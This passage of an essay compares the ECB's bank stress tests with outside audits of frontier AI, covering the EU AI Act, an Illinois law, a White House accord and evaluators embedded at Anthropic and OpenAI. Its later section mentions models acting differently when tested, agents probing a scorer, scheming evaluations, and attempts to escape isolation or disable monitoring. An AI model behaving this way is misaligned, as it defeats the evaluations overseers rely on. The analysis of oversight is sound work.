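The ECB could see the banks' files, call on thousands of reviewers and order banks to raise capital, and it had no earlier verdicts on them to defend. In AI, the European Commission has the most similar legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets it demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

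The ECB had to examine every bank before its powers began, but the Commission did not have to test every major model before its own powers did. The Act leaves most testing to developers, and the Commission can step in when their information is inadequate or when it suspects a serious risk. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

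An Illinois law will require outside audits from 1 January 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law's heaviest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, send the full report to the state and publish a redacted summary.

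The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. The framework must define thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe how outsiders evaluate that risk, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Because the developer writes the framework, it might pass by setting a lenient threshold and keeping to it. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, or 0.6% of the revenue that triggers the heaviest duties.

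During the debate over the bill, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both have a point. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own rules, but clean audit reports did not prevent Ireland's banking crisis. California legislators have proposed a register of AI auditors, which would make them easier to find but would not by itself show that they were competent.

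The British and American government institutes have relevant expertise but depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic submit models to the UK's AI Security Institute voluntarily. Retail Banker International reported that when someone proposed that the institute examine general-purpose models for banks, a government spokesperson said it was focused on research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes a wider voluntary federal scheme for advanced models, set up by executive order.

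On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined. A developer could therefore choose an inexperienced firm, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise.

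### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting some evaluators work inside the company. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that METR's team at Anthropic has laptops, office space and employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can ask METR to leave out specific information, such as sensitive customer data, and METR can disclose the omission. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier, and those in the lowest tier still need approval to publish.

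OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months on questions such as whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

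An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

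Evaluators can also depend on the companies they test for money. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties of this kind. The Irish and Spanish consultants may also have wanted more work, but they worked for the central bank, not the banks under review.

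A public authority could use the embedded evaluators without leaving developers in charge of them by choosing each developer's evaluator, paying the evaluator from an industry levy and receiving the unredacted report. The ECB similarly relied on national staff and outside auditors but wrote the rules and could overrule their findings. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. In the United States, such an agency would need powers that the accord does not provide.

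### How AI models differ from banks

Unlike a bank loan, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The Hugging Face agents, for example, spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said he doubts that results reveal much outside the specific test settings, even without deliberate deception.

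Banks did adapt to their examination, though, as German banks did by selling risky bonds before the ECB's review date. Just as the ECB could have chosen a date that had already passed, an AI evaluator can examine records of ordinary use from before anyone announced the test. Apollo plans to look at OpenAI's internal use as well as its tests. Such records may contain few opportunities for serious misbehaviour, so evaluators still need artificial scenarios. They can run each one with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. Controls of this kind are often missing. In 2025 the UK institute criticised many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims for lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

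Catastrophes are harder to estimate because there is no record of past losses. Suppose a model causes no catastrophe in 4,000 test runs. The usual 95% upper limit on its true rate is then about 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%. If customers made a million similar runs a day, that limit would allow as many as 750 catastrophes a day. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the test alone cannot rule it out.

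Like AI evaluators, bank testers sometimes lacked data. BlackRock, for example, applied British repossession rates to Irish mortgages. AI evaluators can count warning signs that are more common than catastrophes, such as attempts to escape isolation or disable monitoring. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which should gradually build a record. But nobody knows how many escape attempts correspond to one catastrophe, whereas BlackRock's rates came from actual repossessions.

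AI developers also have no remedy quite as general as capital. An extra €1 million of capital absorbs €1 million of losses, whether they come from mortgages, shipping loans or fraud. AI safeguards are more specific. For example, a filter that blocks customers' requests for malware may not stop an agent from attacking a company on its own. Limiting who can use a model, or what it can connect to, protects against a wider range of dangers, but these limits become much less effective once a developer has published the weights, because it cannot recall every copy. Capital had limits too, since Monte dei Paschi raised it repeatedly without becoming a sound bank.

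There are also few qualified evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that the bank comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. The ECB's 2014 review employed about 46 people per bank at its height, but a team of six could still re-score 200 transcripts or challenge a few important claims.

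Training more evaluators will take time, and it will not help unless developers give them access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Laws such as the AI Act can compel a developer to open its files, but evaluators may still need its engineers to explain them. The ECB's reviewers also depended on the banks for documents, but they could at least judge a loan by asking an independent valuer what the building securing it was worth.
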